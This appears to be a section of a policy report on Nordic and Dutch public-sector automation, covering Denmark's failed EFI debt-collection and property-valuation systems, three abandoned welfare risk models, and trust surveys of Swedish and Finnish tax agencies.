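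A survey project at the University of Southern Denmark studies Danes' trust in, worries about and understanding of AI and digitalisation (Digital Democracy Centre, 2026). Its May 2026 report covers support for AI in the public sector. A survey of attitudes to public-sector AI in general could miss a loss of trust in one authority, unless its questions name that authority.

The next official figures will be harder to interpret because of a huge leak of personal identity numbers, carried out with a program built by AI. Computerworld's *AI byggede programmet bag gigantisk CPR-læk* (2026) reported the leak in October. If trust in digital services falls in the next survey, the leak will be a more obvious cause than the fraud models.

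## Debt collection and property valuation in Denmark's tax administration

Denmark's tax administration has had two large failures with automated systems, and each affected far more people than the fraud checks at Udbetaling Danmark. EFI, a debt collection system, took money from people unlawfully until the government scrapped it in 2015. The current home valuation system, which is used to set property taxes, replaced a method that auditors had discredited, and it drew widespread complaints when owners saw their provisional valuations in September 2023. EFI applied fixed rules to data about debtors, while the valuation system uses statistical models to estimate sale prices, but poor data caused much of the harm in both cases.

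### How EFI collected debts

Several Danish authorities used to collect debts to the state and the municipalities. According to the tax ministry, Skatteministeriet, the tax administration, then called SKAT, took over this work in November 2005 and used several separate systems for the next eight years. The government had planned to introduce a single system, Et Fælles Inddrivelsessystem (literally "a common collection system"), in 2007 (Folketingets Ombudsmand, 2014), but SKAT did not put the first part into use until September 2013. The launch caused so many problems that the national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, began an investigation on its own initiative in June 2014, which became its report *SKATs forvaltning af restancer*.

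Public bodies sent SKAT their unpaid claims, such as taxes, police fines and nursery bills. EFI calculated how much each debtor could afford to pay and could then impose an instalment plan, deduct money from their wages, or keep money the state owed them, such as a tax refund. A claim lapses if the authority does not act in time, so the system also had to record when each claim would expire and which steps extended the deadline.

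In 2015 the ministry asked Kammeradvokaten, the government's legal adviser, to check parts of the system. Kammeradvokaten concluded in *Rapport om legalitetsanalyse af EFI-delsystemfunktionaliteter, Lønindeholdelse, Tvungne Betalingsordninger, og Betalingsevneberegning Budget* (8 September 2015) that the collection was unlawful on a number of points. Its lawyers had to rely on test cases and workshops with staff, because there was hardly any accurate documentation and SKAT had no overall picture of what the system decided in individual cases.

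According to EFI's own records, 3.9% of its claims had lapsed. EFI still used them to withhold money from people, without any check, and nobody could tell the lawyers how many people had such claims. EFI also imposed instalment plans without first letting the debtor comment, which made all these decisions invalid in principle. In a smaller number of cases, it deducted more from wages than it had announced, or kept deducting after the person had paid off the debt and refunded the excess later.

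EFI calculated what people could afford to pay without using the most recent income data, although the law required it to use them. It also broke data protection law by running the calculation for everyone in its records, including people who had never owed anything, and by keeping a register of everyone who received child benefits. Debtors who thought they could not afford the payments could send in a household budget, but staff had to process these manually because the system could not. In 2015 about 4,000 budgets were waiting, some since June 2014, and SKAT dealt with the newest first.

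EFI also failed to collect money that people did owe. In 2014, claims worth about 1.3 billion kroner (175 million euros) lapsed by accident, according to DKNYT's *85 mio. kr. kommunal gæld forældet*. Almost 900 million kroner of this was unpaid tax.

### Eleven years of repairs

Scrapping EFI did not repair the data. The tax minister later told parliament that the clean-up had proved harder than expected because large parts of the debt records contained errors unrelated to lapsed claims (Skatteministeriet). For some debts, nobody can establish whether the state may still legally collect them. These debts came to 20.1 billion kroner at the end of 2025, or 11% of all debt to the public sector, according to Rigsrevisionen's *Revisionen af statens forvaltning i 2025* (2026). The table gives the auditors' figures for the total debt and the amount collected each year, in billions of kroner at 2025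 prices.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt at the end of the year | 108.8 | 124.5 | 144.9 | 161.0 | 179.0 | 188.0 | 177.1 |
| Collected during the year | 8.1 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 15.3 | 15.1 |

The debt grew by 36 billion kroner in the two years after 2014, but yearly collections fell by less than 1 billion. The loss of EFI therefore explains only part of the growth. Most of it must have come from new debt and from old debt that stayed on the books.

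The ministry sued KMD, the IT company that had supplied EFI, for 692 million kroner. It settled for 200 million, half in cash and half in discounts on other contracts, according to DKNYT's *KMD betaler 200 mio. kr. for det problemramte EFI-system*. The replacement system, PSRM, had a budget of about 1.29 billion kroner. Skatteministeriet told parliament in its funding request that one purpose of the system was to restore trust in public debt collection. PSRM still shares the work with DMI, a part of the old set-up that Kammeradvokaten examined in 2015. The tax administration plans to move the claims from one of its main billing systems into PSRM from mid-2027.

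### Valuing homes with a model

Danish homeowners pay one tax on the value of the whole property and another on the value of the land alone. These taxes are based on public valuations and brought in about 38 billion kroner in 2012, according to Rigsrevisionen's *Den offentlige ejendomsvurdering*. Authorities also use the valuations to calculate fees and inheritance tax. The old valuations were often wrong. Rigsrevisionen found that 75% of detached houses had a valuation above or below their sale price in 2011, and parliament's public accounts committee concluded that the state had not treated owners equally and fairly.

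The government began developing a new system in 2015. Its models estimate a home's price from past home sales and public register data on the property. The buildings register, BBR, records features such as size and year of construction, and planning data show what the owner may build. The land value is what the plot would sell for without buildings. The valuation agency, Vurderingsstyrelsen, sends owners the data it used, and they have four weeks to point out mistakes before it issues a final valuation.

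Mistakes in the registers therefore lead to mistakes in the valuations. In February 2022 officials discussed 7,400 errors in planning data found in the first 50,000 valuations, according to a news report quoted in a parliamentary question (Skatteministeriet's *L 113* (2023)). The model must also produce explanations that a caseworker or an owner can use. When its explanations were inadequate, developers had to adjust it and run the properties through it again, according to *Undersøgelse i 2025 af release- og udsendelsesplaner på ejendomsvurderingsområdet* (2025) by It-tilsynet, the government's IT oversight body.

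These repeats helped delay the valuations by years. By April 2025, Vurderingsstyrelsen had issued final valuations for 1.53 million of 1.76 million homes, based on their value in 2020. It could not reuse the 2020 models unchanged for later years, because a temporary rule had allowed it to ignore business use of homes in the 2020 round. Once that rule ended, it also needed parts of the unfinished models for commercial property.

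### The provisional valuations

New property taxes were due to start in 2024, before the final valuations were ready, so the tax ministry, Skatteministeriet, produced provisional ones. According to Rigsrevisionen, owners could see them online from 12 September 2023. In about 87,000 cases, the land was valued at more than the whole property, land included. The ministry explained that this is not always a mistake but should be very rare for ordinary homes, and that most of the badly wrong valuations were probably in this group.

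Owners had few ways to object. The law allows the agency to make provisional valuations without consulting owners, who cannot appeal against them (Skatteministeriet, *SAU Alm.del*, 2024). People buying or selling a home could ask for a correction if the valuation differed from the expected sale price by more than 20%, and the agency was working out criteria for correcting the most extreme cases (Skatteministeriet). Everyone else had to wait for the final valuation, and in 2026 tax bills were based on provisional valuations for the third year in a row.

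A summer house in Rødhus Klitplantage, in northern Jutland, is one of several documented cases of a visibly wrong valuation. Local plans for summer-house areas often limit how much an owner may build, which makes a plot less valuable. In *Boligskattekaos*, published in the tabloid *B.T.*, Ambrosius (2026) reported that the agency had broken the rules by ignoring such limits in several cases, so owners paid tax on too high a value. Anyone could find the mistake by reading the local plan.

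Suppose empty plots sell for 800,000 kroner where owners may build a large house, and for 500,000 where the local plan allows only a small one. A valuation model that ignores this limit would value both plots at 800,000, which is 60% too much for the second. Denmark taxes 80% of the land value, so at a municipal rate of 1% the second owner would pay 6,400 kroner a year instead of 4,000. People who owned their home before 2024 get a discount if the new rules raised their taxes, which can hide part of such an error until they sell.

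### New errors and a change of practice in 2026

On 7 September 2026 the broadcaster DR revealed that a fault in the model itself had distorted the valuations of about 100,000 flats, a third of the country's owner-occupied flats. *100.000 ejendomsvurderinger lavet forkert* (Elmelund, 2026) reported that some valuations were too high and others too low, and that about 20,000 were wrong by more than 20%. The agency's director, Anne-Sofie Jensen, called the error regrettable but denied that it caused major problems for most of the owners. The same day, *Boligskat-skandalen vokser* (Ambrosius, 2026) reported another error affecting 30,000 owners of shops and offices.

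The tax minister, Jakob Engel-Schmidt, responded within a day by setting up a unit of experienced caseworkers to help owners with difficult cases. He also proposed letting owners get an independent second opinion, for example from a local estate agent (B.T.'s *Ny vurderingsenhed skal hjælpe klemte boligejere* (2026)). After almost two months, 1,500 owners had contacted the unit, and it had closed all but about 140 of the cases (B.T.'s *1500 klemte boligejere har henvendt sig til ny vurderingsenhed* (2026)). That is few compared with the 100,000 faulty flat valuations. Owners whose homes the agency undervalued have little reason to complain, and others may not know that their valuation is wrong.

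The agency had also been turning down many of those who did complain, because it refused to correct a mistake unless the correction would change the valuation by more than 20%. About 80,000 of the 100,000 flats had errors below that limit. Jyllands-Posten's *Skatteminister vil tvinge styrelse til at rette fejl i vurderinger* (2026) reported that the minister ended the practice with immediate effect on 23 November. *Boligejere fik lang næse* (Ambrosius, 2026) reported that the refusals had gone against both the intention of the law and the agency's own legal guidance. The minister was referring to incorrect facts that people can check themselves or look up in BBR. It is less clear that the change helps owners whose facts are right but whose valuation is wrong because of the model.

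Rigsrevisionen (2025) reported that the system had cost 4.9 billion kroner, or about 2,800 kroner for each of the 1.76 million homes, when the project formally ended in June 2025. It ended eight years late, with some functions still missing. The first grant in 2015 was 116 million kroner at the same prices, although it was never meant to cover the whole project. The auditors also calculated that the state could have saved 85 million kroner on appeals between 2022 and 2025 by paying members of the valuation appeal boards per case instead of a fixed sum. The timetable slipped again in September 2026, and thousands of owners will probably not get their final 2022 valuation in 2026, according to *Ny forsinkelse truer tusindvis af boligejere* (Ambrosius, 2026).

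### Measuring trust in the tax administration

In November 2015, two months after EFI's collapse, Søren Gade of the public accounts committee said that "citizens are losing faith in the tax system" (The Copenhagen Post's *Tax authority roundly criticised* (2015)). This was a politician's judgement rather than a measurement, and the committee was criticising SKAT's management as a whole, not only EFI. That August, SKAT had also disclosed that it had paid billions of kroner in dividend tax refunds to people who weren't entitled to them. Even if a survey had found a fall in trust that autumn, it would have been hard to say how much of it was due to debt collection.

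Skattestyrelsen, the agency that now handles ordinary taxes, does measure trust. Its *Mål- og resultatplan* (2026) provides for a reputation survey of a representative sample of the Danish population in every even-numbered year, with particular attention to trust in the agency. The target for the 2026 survey, planned for the third quarter, was at least 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Without the scores from earlier rounds, the target does not show the direction of change.

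Even a full set of scores for Skattestyrelsen could not show how EFI affected trust, because the agency has existed only since 2018, when the government split SKAT into seven agencies. A comparison would need ratings of SKAT from before September 2015 and ratings of its successors on the same question. Debt collection also went to Gældsstyrelsen and property valuation to Vurderingsstyrelsen, so a person could trust Skattestyrelsen but not their property valuation.

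Broader surveys do not show how the valuations affected trust. Danish trust in the civil service barely moved between the OECD's last two surveys, but the 2023 survey took place in October and November, after property owners had seen the provisional valuations, so it cannot provide a baseline from before the complaints. Trust in public digital services rose over the same two years, but that survey does not ask about tax or valuations.

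This is a missed opportunity, because property valuation is one of the few cases in which an ordinary national survey could detect a reaction. Unlike the Dutch and Swedish victims, homeowners are numerous. More than a million Danish households own their home, so a sample of 1,000 people would include hundreds whose homes are valued. A survey that asked about Vurderingsstyrelsen by name could compare owners with tenants before and after a round of valuations.

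Satisfaction with the tax administration's help is different from trust in its decisions. Skattestyrelsen asks people to rate its help right after they phone or write, and aims for an average of at least 4 out of 5. Skatteforvaltningen's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026), which covers all seven agencies, reports high satisfaction with guidance on both taxes and property. But a caller can be satisfied with an official's help and still distrust the valuation that prompted the call, as some of the Dutch interviewees distrusted the institution but not its staff.

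Tax payment is also weak evidence of public trust. The agency aims for people and companies to pay at least 92.7% of taxes on time by value, so large companies count for far more than households. Danish employers deduct income tax before paying wages, so most employees cannot withhold it in protest. The rise since 2014 in debt owed to public authorities does not show that Danes became less willing to pay, because the state was struggling to collect what they already owed.

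### Do scandals make agencies more closed?

*Caught in a vicious spiral*, from the Rockwool Foundation, a Danish foundation that supports social research, argues in its subtitle that scandals about public digitalisation lead to more secrecy and more mistakes. Two steps in this argument need testing, that criticism makes an agency share less than it did before and that this secrecy then causes mistakes or allows them to continue. Both are plausible, since officials who fear bad publicity have a reason to say little, and an agency that says little gets fewer warnings from outsiders.

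EFI gives little support to the first step, because much of the secrecy came before the scandal. The ombudsman had asked the ministry to tell him the result of a review of SKAT's IT work. While he waited, he learned from newspapers that lawyers were examining EFI (Folketingets Ombudsmand). SKAT also could not be open about how EFI worked, because it did not know. The problem was missing documentation more than deliberate secrecy.

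The valuation project fits the theory better, at least for a time. In 2021, six years after EFI's collapse, the public accounts committee responded to Rigsrevisionen's *Beretning om Skatteministeriets styring af det nye ejendomsvurderingssystem* by rebuking the ministry for giving parliament a misleading picture of the project's finances. In 2023 the ministry was late in reporting on progress. But the auditors kept checking, and by November 2025 they were satisfied that it was keeping parliament informed on time. Public criticism seems to have made the ministry more open with parliament.

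The agency has been less open with the press and owners. In May 2026, *B.T.* began asking why the agency kept ignoring building limits on summer houses. *Boligejere efterladt i uvished* (Ambrosius, 2026) reports that the agency postponed its answer again in September, making the wait at least four and a half months. The delay may be a reaction to years of bad press, or the agency may have been short of staff or had no good answer. Telling which would require knowing how quickly it answered similar questions before the scandals.

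The agency's closedness better explains why mistakes lasted than why they arose. The valuation errors came from planning data, faulty models and a rushed timetable. But owners know more about their homes than any register records, and the agency made little use of that knowledge when it issued provisional valuations without consulting them and then refused to correct smaller errors. Lawmakers ruled out consultation and appeals for provisional valuations, so fear of scandal in the agency cannot explain why owners had neither.

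The ministry's later projects have had mixed results. It expected to finish PSRM, the system that replaced EFI, 0.9% over budget. In 2026, however, the auditors found that two other IT projects still did not meet the state's requirements, and that the ministry had put one of them into use despite critical errors.

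## Three welfare models stopped before full use

The Dutch, Swedish and Danish agencies described so far had used their systems on the public for years before they repaired or withdrew them. Three other public bodies stopped before full use. The Danish municipality of Gladsaxe planned a model to find vulnerable children, the Norwegian welfare agency NAV built one to predict the length of sick leave, and Amsterdam tested one that chose which welfare applications to investigate.

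### Gladsaxe's search for vulnerable children

Gladsaxe, a municipality of about 70,000 people near Copenhagen, noticed in 2016 that it often didn't identify children in distress until they were 8 to 12 years old, although separate departments had seen signs earlier. Managers wanted to combine what the departments knew. *Hvorfor Gladsaxemodellen fejlede* (Kristensen, 2022) reconstructs the project from municipal documents and 13 interviews with local politicians, managers and staff.

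Staff picked 44 possible risk indicators for children up to the age of six, such as support from the educational psychology service. They drew on research, ten case files and colleagues' advice. They planned to train a model on data about every child of that age in the municipality, comparing those already classed as vulnerable with the rest. They chose a decision tree, which divides children into smaller and smaller groups, one indicator at a time, and gives each group a percentage risk. A professional would then either delete the case or ask the family for consent to go further. If the family refused, staff would delete the case.

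The public heard about a points system instead. The Eticas Foundation repeats reports that it gave 3,000 points for mental illness, 1,000 for a missed doctor's appointment, 500 for unemployment and 300 for a missed dentist's appointment. Danes mocked it with jokes about single parents who forgot the dentist. Kristensen considers the points system a media misunderstanding. Both accounts may be partly true, because the municipality's director for children and culture told him that the model kept changing during development.

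### Protest, a stolen computer and a lost majority

Gladsaxe needed an exemption from the law to combine the data. The municipal council approved the application in September 2017 by 24 votes to 1. The ministry rejected it in December, but indicated that a new data protection act would make the project possible. On 1 March 2018 the government cited Gladsaxe as an inspiration in its plan for what it called ghettos, and the project then drew heavy criticism in the national press. Critics compared it to George Orwell's *1984*, East Germany and China. They objected to surveillance, secrecy and the risk that someone would misuse the data, but few objected to the aim of finding vulnerable children earlier.

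The project continued after the protest. No local politician moved to end it, the minister for children defended it in June, and staff worked on the model until November. But the new act did not provide the legal basis Gladsaxe had hoped for, staff struggled with poor data, and from the autumn, managers gave priority to projects that did not use a model.

On 3 December 2018, thieves took four computers from the town hall. One held a spreadsheet with about 20,000 personal identity numbers. The theft was not directly connected to the model, but the press linked the two. On 14 December the Liberal Alliance, one of the governing parties, withdrew its support, which ended any chance of a majority in parliament. The municipality's steering group shelved the project in January 2019.

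Public protest was only part of the reason the Gladsaxe model ended. The municipality never had legal permission to run it, and the theft gave politicians a new reason to drop it. Staff had not finished the model, so there are no results to show whether it would have found children whom professionals missed.

Instead of building a substitute, Gladsaxe continued the staff-led projects it had started under the same strategy, including a family support team of four that had already worked with several hundred families. *Helhedsindsats for udsatte familier*, by Hjelmar, Jakobsen and colleagues, evaluated a programme in which family coordinators bring together the different kinds of help a family receives, and Kristensen describes the results as very good. In April 2019 the municipality also decided to fund seven more full-time posts in information security.

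### NAV's forecast of sick leave

Norwegian law requires NAV to hold a meeting with a person on sick leave, the employer and the doctor by week 26, unless the meeting is clearly unnecessary. An adviser has to decide in about week 17 whether to hold the meeting, based on a guess about whether the person will be back at work nine weeks later. NAV suspected it held too many meetings and trained a model to predict how long each absence would last.

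The model's inputs included diagnoses, earlier sick leave and doctors' free-text comments on the sick note. Advisers would see the prediction with three factors that pointed to a longer absence and three that pointed to a shorter one. They would also see whether the employer and the person on leave wanted a meeting, and then decide for themselves.

NAV brought the nearly finished tool to the Norwegian Data Protection Authority's sandbox, a programme in which the authority advises selected organisations on how to follow the law. In the project's final report, NAV (2022), the authority treated using the model and developing it as separate legal questions. NAV could probably use a model to decide about a meeting, because the law already lets it process a sick person's data for that purpose. But developing the model meant processing sensitive health data about large numbers of people who were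 no longer on sick leave and to whom the meeting rules did not apply. The authority doubted that the law allowed this, and without a legal basis for developing the model, NAV could not use it either.

The report gives no figures for the model's accuracy or bias, though NAV had designed a way to compare errors across groups such as men and women, age groups and diagnoses. NAV considered a missed meeting worse than an unnecessary one, since the law requires a meeting in cases of doubt. A correct forecast could still lead to a bad recommendation, as with pregnant women, who may have long absences for which a meeting is pointless. Checking for discrimination could also require NAV to collect even more sensitive data, such as characteristics the model did not use.

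There is no record of a formal decision to stop. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority said in *NAV* that participants in the sandbox may ignore its conclusions, but that NAV would need clear legislation to develop the model further. In 2024 Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, found that NAV's legal basis was still unresolved. The state pension fund, which answers to the same ministry, had a clear legal basis, so lawmakers could close the gap for NAV. In *Høringssvar fra Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet til ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), its comment on a proposed AI law, NAV warned that conclusions from early sandbox projects could become the accepted answer even though the law was poorly understood when they were reached.

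Advisers continued to decide about meetings without the model. NAV has since tried a simpler way to direct its help. After eight weeks of sick leave, it sent people a few questions about their expectations of returning to work, according to *Følgeevaluering av to regionale utprøvinger med kartlegging av sykmeldtes jobbforventninger*. NAV did not present this as a replacement for the model. It did not rule out AI either, and wrote in its 2025 comment on the proposed law that it might itself supply AI systems that assess people's right to benefits.

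### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the childcare benefits scandal broke, and its officials wanted to show that they had learned from such failures. The city gave reporters several versions of the model and ran tests for them on data it could not legally share. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* published the results together in an article, which the Pulitzer Center also published as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

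A caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of their investigations. Smart Check was meant to take over the initial selection, so that investigators would check fewer people and find mistakes in a larger share of cases. The city projected that this would save 2.4 million euros a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

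The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, including previous benefits, assets and the number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They used a type of model whose predictions are relatively easy to explain, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The city first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and, in response to its comments, reduced the number of variables and dropped age. The council still withdrew after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It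 considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also objected, arguing that correcting the bias against migrants as a whole could leave a bias against subgroups such as migrant women, and that the state should not judge people by predictions of their behaviour. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed to the project because its members feared another scandal. The city went ahead with the project.

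### The bias tests and the reweighting

The city defined a fair model as one that wrongly flags the same share of each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the choice with figures from the original model. The model flagged 53% of applicants without Dutch nationality, and about a third of those flags were wrong, so it wrongly flagged 17.7% of the group. It flagged 35% of Dutch applicants, and about 40% of those flags were wrong, so it wrongly flagged 13.7% of the group. By the city's definition, the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants. But a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong, so by another common definition the model was unfair to Dutch applicants.

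The two definitions conflict whenever one group makes more mistakes than another. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applications from one group are faulty, and 50 of 1,000 from another. A model that catches half of the faulty applications in each group and wrongly flags 40 people in each is fair by Amsterdam's definition. But 44% of its flags in the first group are wrong (40 of 90), compared with 62% in the second (40 of 65).

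The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The team corrected this by reweighting the training data. Among past applicants whose files had deserved an investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among the rest. This weakened the link in the data between faulty applications and characteristics more common among non-Western applicants, so the model relied less on those characteristics.

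The table shows whom caseworkers and each version of the model were more likely to flag wrongly.

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals | Women |
| Original model | People without Dutch nationality, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, same applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch nationals | Women, by 22% |

Reweighting removed most of the bias against migrants on the old applications. But full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened. The difference in how often flags were wrong for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew. The city still judged the model fit for live use, partly because it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's own tests.

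### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, dates the pilot from April to July, but Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was supposed to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

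The accounts disagree on whether caseworkers also screened the same applications during the pilot. The three newsrooms' joint article says they did, while Lighthouse Reports' own account says the model had fully replaced them. If the model had replaced them, the comparison with caseworkers relies on results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

The cut-off score was probably part of the problem. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved an investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. A model trained on so many such cases can easily flag too many ordinary ones. Lighthouse Reports argues that the city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off, but that the new bias was harder to explain.

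The pilot may have been too small to measure that bias reliably. If the model flagged a fifth of the 1,600 applications and half of those flags were wrong, it wrongly flagged 160 people. With equal numbers of male and female applicants, a 22% gap would mean 88 women and 72 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The city could not tell whether the bias was real, and de Koning said it could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others on the team wanted more time, perhaps 12 months, to test and improve the model.

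Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have struggled to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The city estimated it had spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 euros for Deloitte, but the figure is rough because existing staff did much of the work.

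Caseworkers took over the selection again. The register entry, last updated in September 2025, listed the model as out of use but still described it as fairer and more effective than staff. It did not mention the pilot's results.

### Did stopping protect trust?

None of these accounts includes a survey of residents before and after the stop. The claim that stopping protected trust therefore rests on commentary and on interviews with people who were involved.

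The claim is most explicit in Gladsaxe, where Kristensen concludes that managers and politicians came to believe they had to end the project to keep residents' trust. One council member feared that families would turn away health visitors, the nurses who visit homes with young children, if they thought the nurses were collecting data for a risk model. A loss of trust could plausibly do harm in this way, and the municipality could have checked by counting refused visits before and after March 2018. Kristensen reports no such count, and he did not interview residents.

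His interviewees also had a reason to present the decision as a matter of principle, since parliament had already made the project impossible. The theft of the identity numbers gave residents a separate reason for distrust. Three years after the municipality shelved the plan, Kristensen described it as still a prominent reference point in Danish debate.

Benefit recipients in Amsterdam already distrusted the city before it developed the model. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council, who was not surprised when the pilot failed. She and other advocates were at least as concerned about low benefits, constant demands for documents and officials' suspicion of recipients as about the model, and none of these problems changed when the city dropped Smart Check. The city said national welfare law creates distrust by obliging municipalities to punish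 people. If that is right, stopping the model may have prevented further damage, but it gave recipients little reason to trust the city more.

The NAV project attracted much less public attention, so any effect on trust was probably small. It would also be hard to separate from the effect of the agency's wrongful benefit convictions, which came to light in 2019.

### The case against stopping early

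Stopping a model also has drawbacks. Gladsaxe's former chief executive spoke of a "double ethic", meaning that a municipality must justify not using its data as well as using it, because a child in danger may go unnoticed. Riksrevisjonen saw a large risk that legal uncertainty would delay useful AI across the Norwegian state. In a separate audit, it found that NAV's follow-up of people on sick leave, the service the model was meant to improve, was not good enough.

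These arguments are strongest where the model works, and nobody has shown that any of the three models does. Amsterdam's projected savings would have covered the cost of the project in about three months, but the projection assumed that the model would outperform caseworkers, and in the pilot it did not. In Gladsaxe and at NAV, the case for the model remains untested. NAV's case is more persuasive because an unnecessary meeting does little harm and a person the model overlooked could still ask for one, whereas a mistake in Gladsaxe could have brought a family under suspicion of neglect.

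Stopping a model leaves decisions to caseworkers, who are biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the decision to stop "a bit like no decision", because it returned the city to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials. The sandbox report on NAV's model argued that a model makes unfairness measurable when it would otherwise be hidden in thousands of daily decisions. But it added that a model can spread the same unfairness much more widely than any one adviser, and that people may find unfair treatment by a machine more intrusive.

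Opponents of Smart Check did not defend the old process. Van der Vliet said her council had always considered it discriminatory. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thought the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person, and de Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who do not apply. The city could also use what it learned about its caseworkers' bias to correct it without a model. It promised a report on that bias, but by June 2025 had postponed publication several times.

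## Tax agencies that automated and kept high trust

The Swedish and Finnish tax agencies have automated on a far larger scale than Gladsaxe, NAV or Amsterdam planned to, and most people trust them. In Finland, a computer settles about nine in ten personal income tax assessments without an official looking at them. The surveys suggest that automation has not visibly harmed trust, but they don't show that good automation builds it.

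### From payslip to tax decision

Both agencies rely on information from third parties. Employers report wages and banks report interest, so each agency can fill in most of an ordinary employee's tax return and ask the employee to check it. Sweden has done this since the mid-1990s, and since 2019 Swedish employers have reported each employee's pay and tax every month. Swedish taxpayers with nothing to add can approve the return online in a few minutes. Since July 2018, a broadly worded provision in Swedish law has also allowed agencies to decide cases automatically.

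The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle automaattista päätöksentekoa verotus- ja tulliasioissa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022), a bill on automated decisions in taxation and customs, describes how the Finnish Tax Administration sets wage withholding. Before the tax year starts, the agency calculates what percentage an employer should withhold from an employee's wages and sends the employee a tax card. It made about 8 million decisions on withholding and advance payments in 2021, and computers do practically all the basic calculations. An employee who thinks the percentage is wrong has to ask for a new one before formally objecting.

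A taxpayer's employer reports her wages to a national incomes register. In spring she receives her pre-filled return, which leaves out the cost of her long commute because nobody reports that to the state. She adds 1,500 euros for it online.

The computer then checks her return against rules that officials wrote in advance, to find cases that a person should examine. The rules include euro limits for particular deductions, warning signs from another type of tax, and contradictions in the data. If the limit for commuting costs were 3,000 euros (an invented figure), Aino's claim would pass and the computer would issue her tax decision. An official would examine a claim of 4,000 euros, and would have to hear her side before departing substantially from what she had declared.

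The Tax Administration makes over 16 million decisions a year. It fully automates about 5 million of the 5.5 million decisions on personal income tax, 430,000 of the 490,000 on company income tax and over 2 million of the 2.2 million on property tax. The government argued that officials could not do this work on time without a huge increase in staff, and that having them work through undisputed figures one by one would not make the decisions more accurate.

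### How the system treats mistakes

The Finnish tax agency's computer accepts what a taxpayer declares unless a rule selects it for review. According to Ihalainen, who studied this selection process, the practice developed before lawmakers wrote it into law, and nobody closely examines the cases the computer does not select. A mistaken deduction is therefore more likely to cost the treasury money than to cost the taxpayer money. Selection also has milder consequences than it had for Swedish parents on benefits, because a Finnish taxpayer usually only has to explain a figure.

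The computer does impose penalties, including nearly 300,000 late-filing fees in 2021. The fees follow a fixed scale and involve no judgement about the person's intentions. The agency also imposes tax increases for more serious failings, and about 25,000 taxpayers received one in ordinary income taxation that year. The computer imposed these automatically only on companies and other organisations that had not filed a return, so an official would have decided any tax increase for Aino.

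Taxpayers can also correct mistakes afterwards. If Aino forgets to claim for her commute, she can file an objection online, free of charge. People filed 76,758 objections about personal income tax in 2020, a little over one for every 100 decisions, and the authorities had accepted 73.5% of them by March 2022. Most objections came from people claiming a deduction for the first time, so the high acceptance rate does not mean that most of the disputed decisions were faulty. Of the personal income tax objections settled in early 2022, 61% had taken less than six months, which the government considers a reasonable time, but 15% had taken more than a year.

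People who cannot pay on time can ask for a payment plan. In 2019 the agency approved about 46,000 requests and refused about 1,100, and the computer handled almost half of the plans by itself. Dutch officials, by contrast, denied such plans to the parents they had labelled fraudulent.

### What the surveys show

The Swedish Tax Agency (Skatteverket) has surveyed the public every year since 2010. *Skatteverkets årliga attitydundersökning 2025* (Persson, 2026) reports the answers of 1,193 people aged 18 to 79. The table gives the share who agreed with each statement, excluding people with no opinion. It also gives the agency's balance measure from the SOM Institute's separate survey.

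| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the way the Tax Agency does its job | 81% | 84% | 82% | 79% | 82% |
| Trust the way it handles information about them | 85% | 85% | 83% | 85% | 84% |
| Trust public agencies in general | 67% | 69% | 68% | 67% | 68% |
| Tax Agency, SOM balance | +55 | +54 | +54 | +58 | +54 |

Persson describes trust in the agency as stable at around 80% since 2019. The drop from 84% in 2022 to 79% in 2024 is larger than chance would usually produce, but the survey's response rate fell from 55% to 37% over the same period, so the two samples may not be comparable. Only 17% of 18- to 29-year-olds replied in 2025. The agency gives extra weight to the young people who did answer, which helps only if they resemble those who did not.

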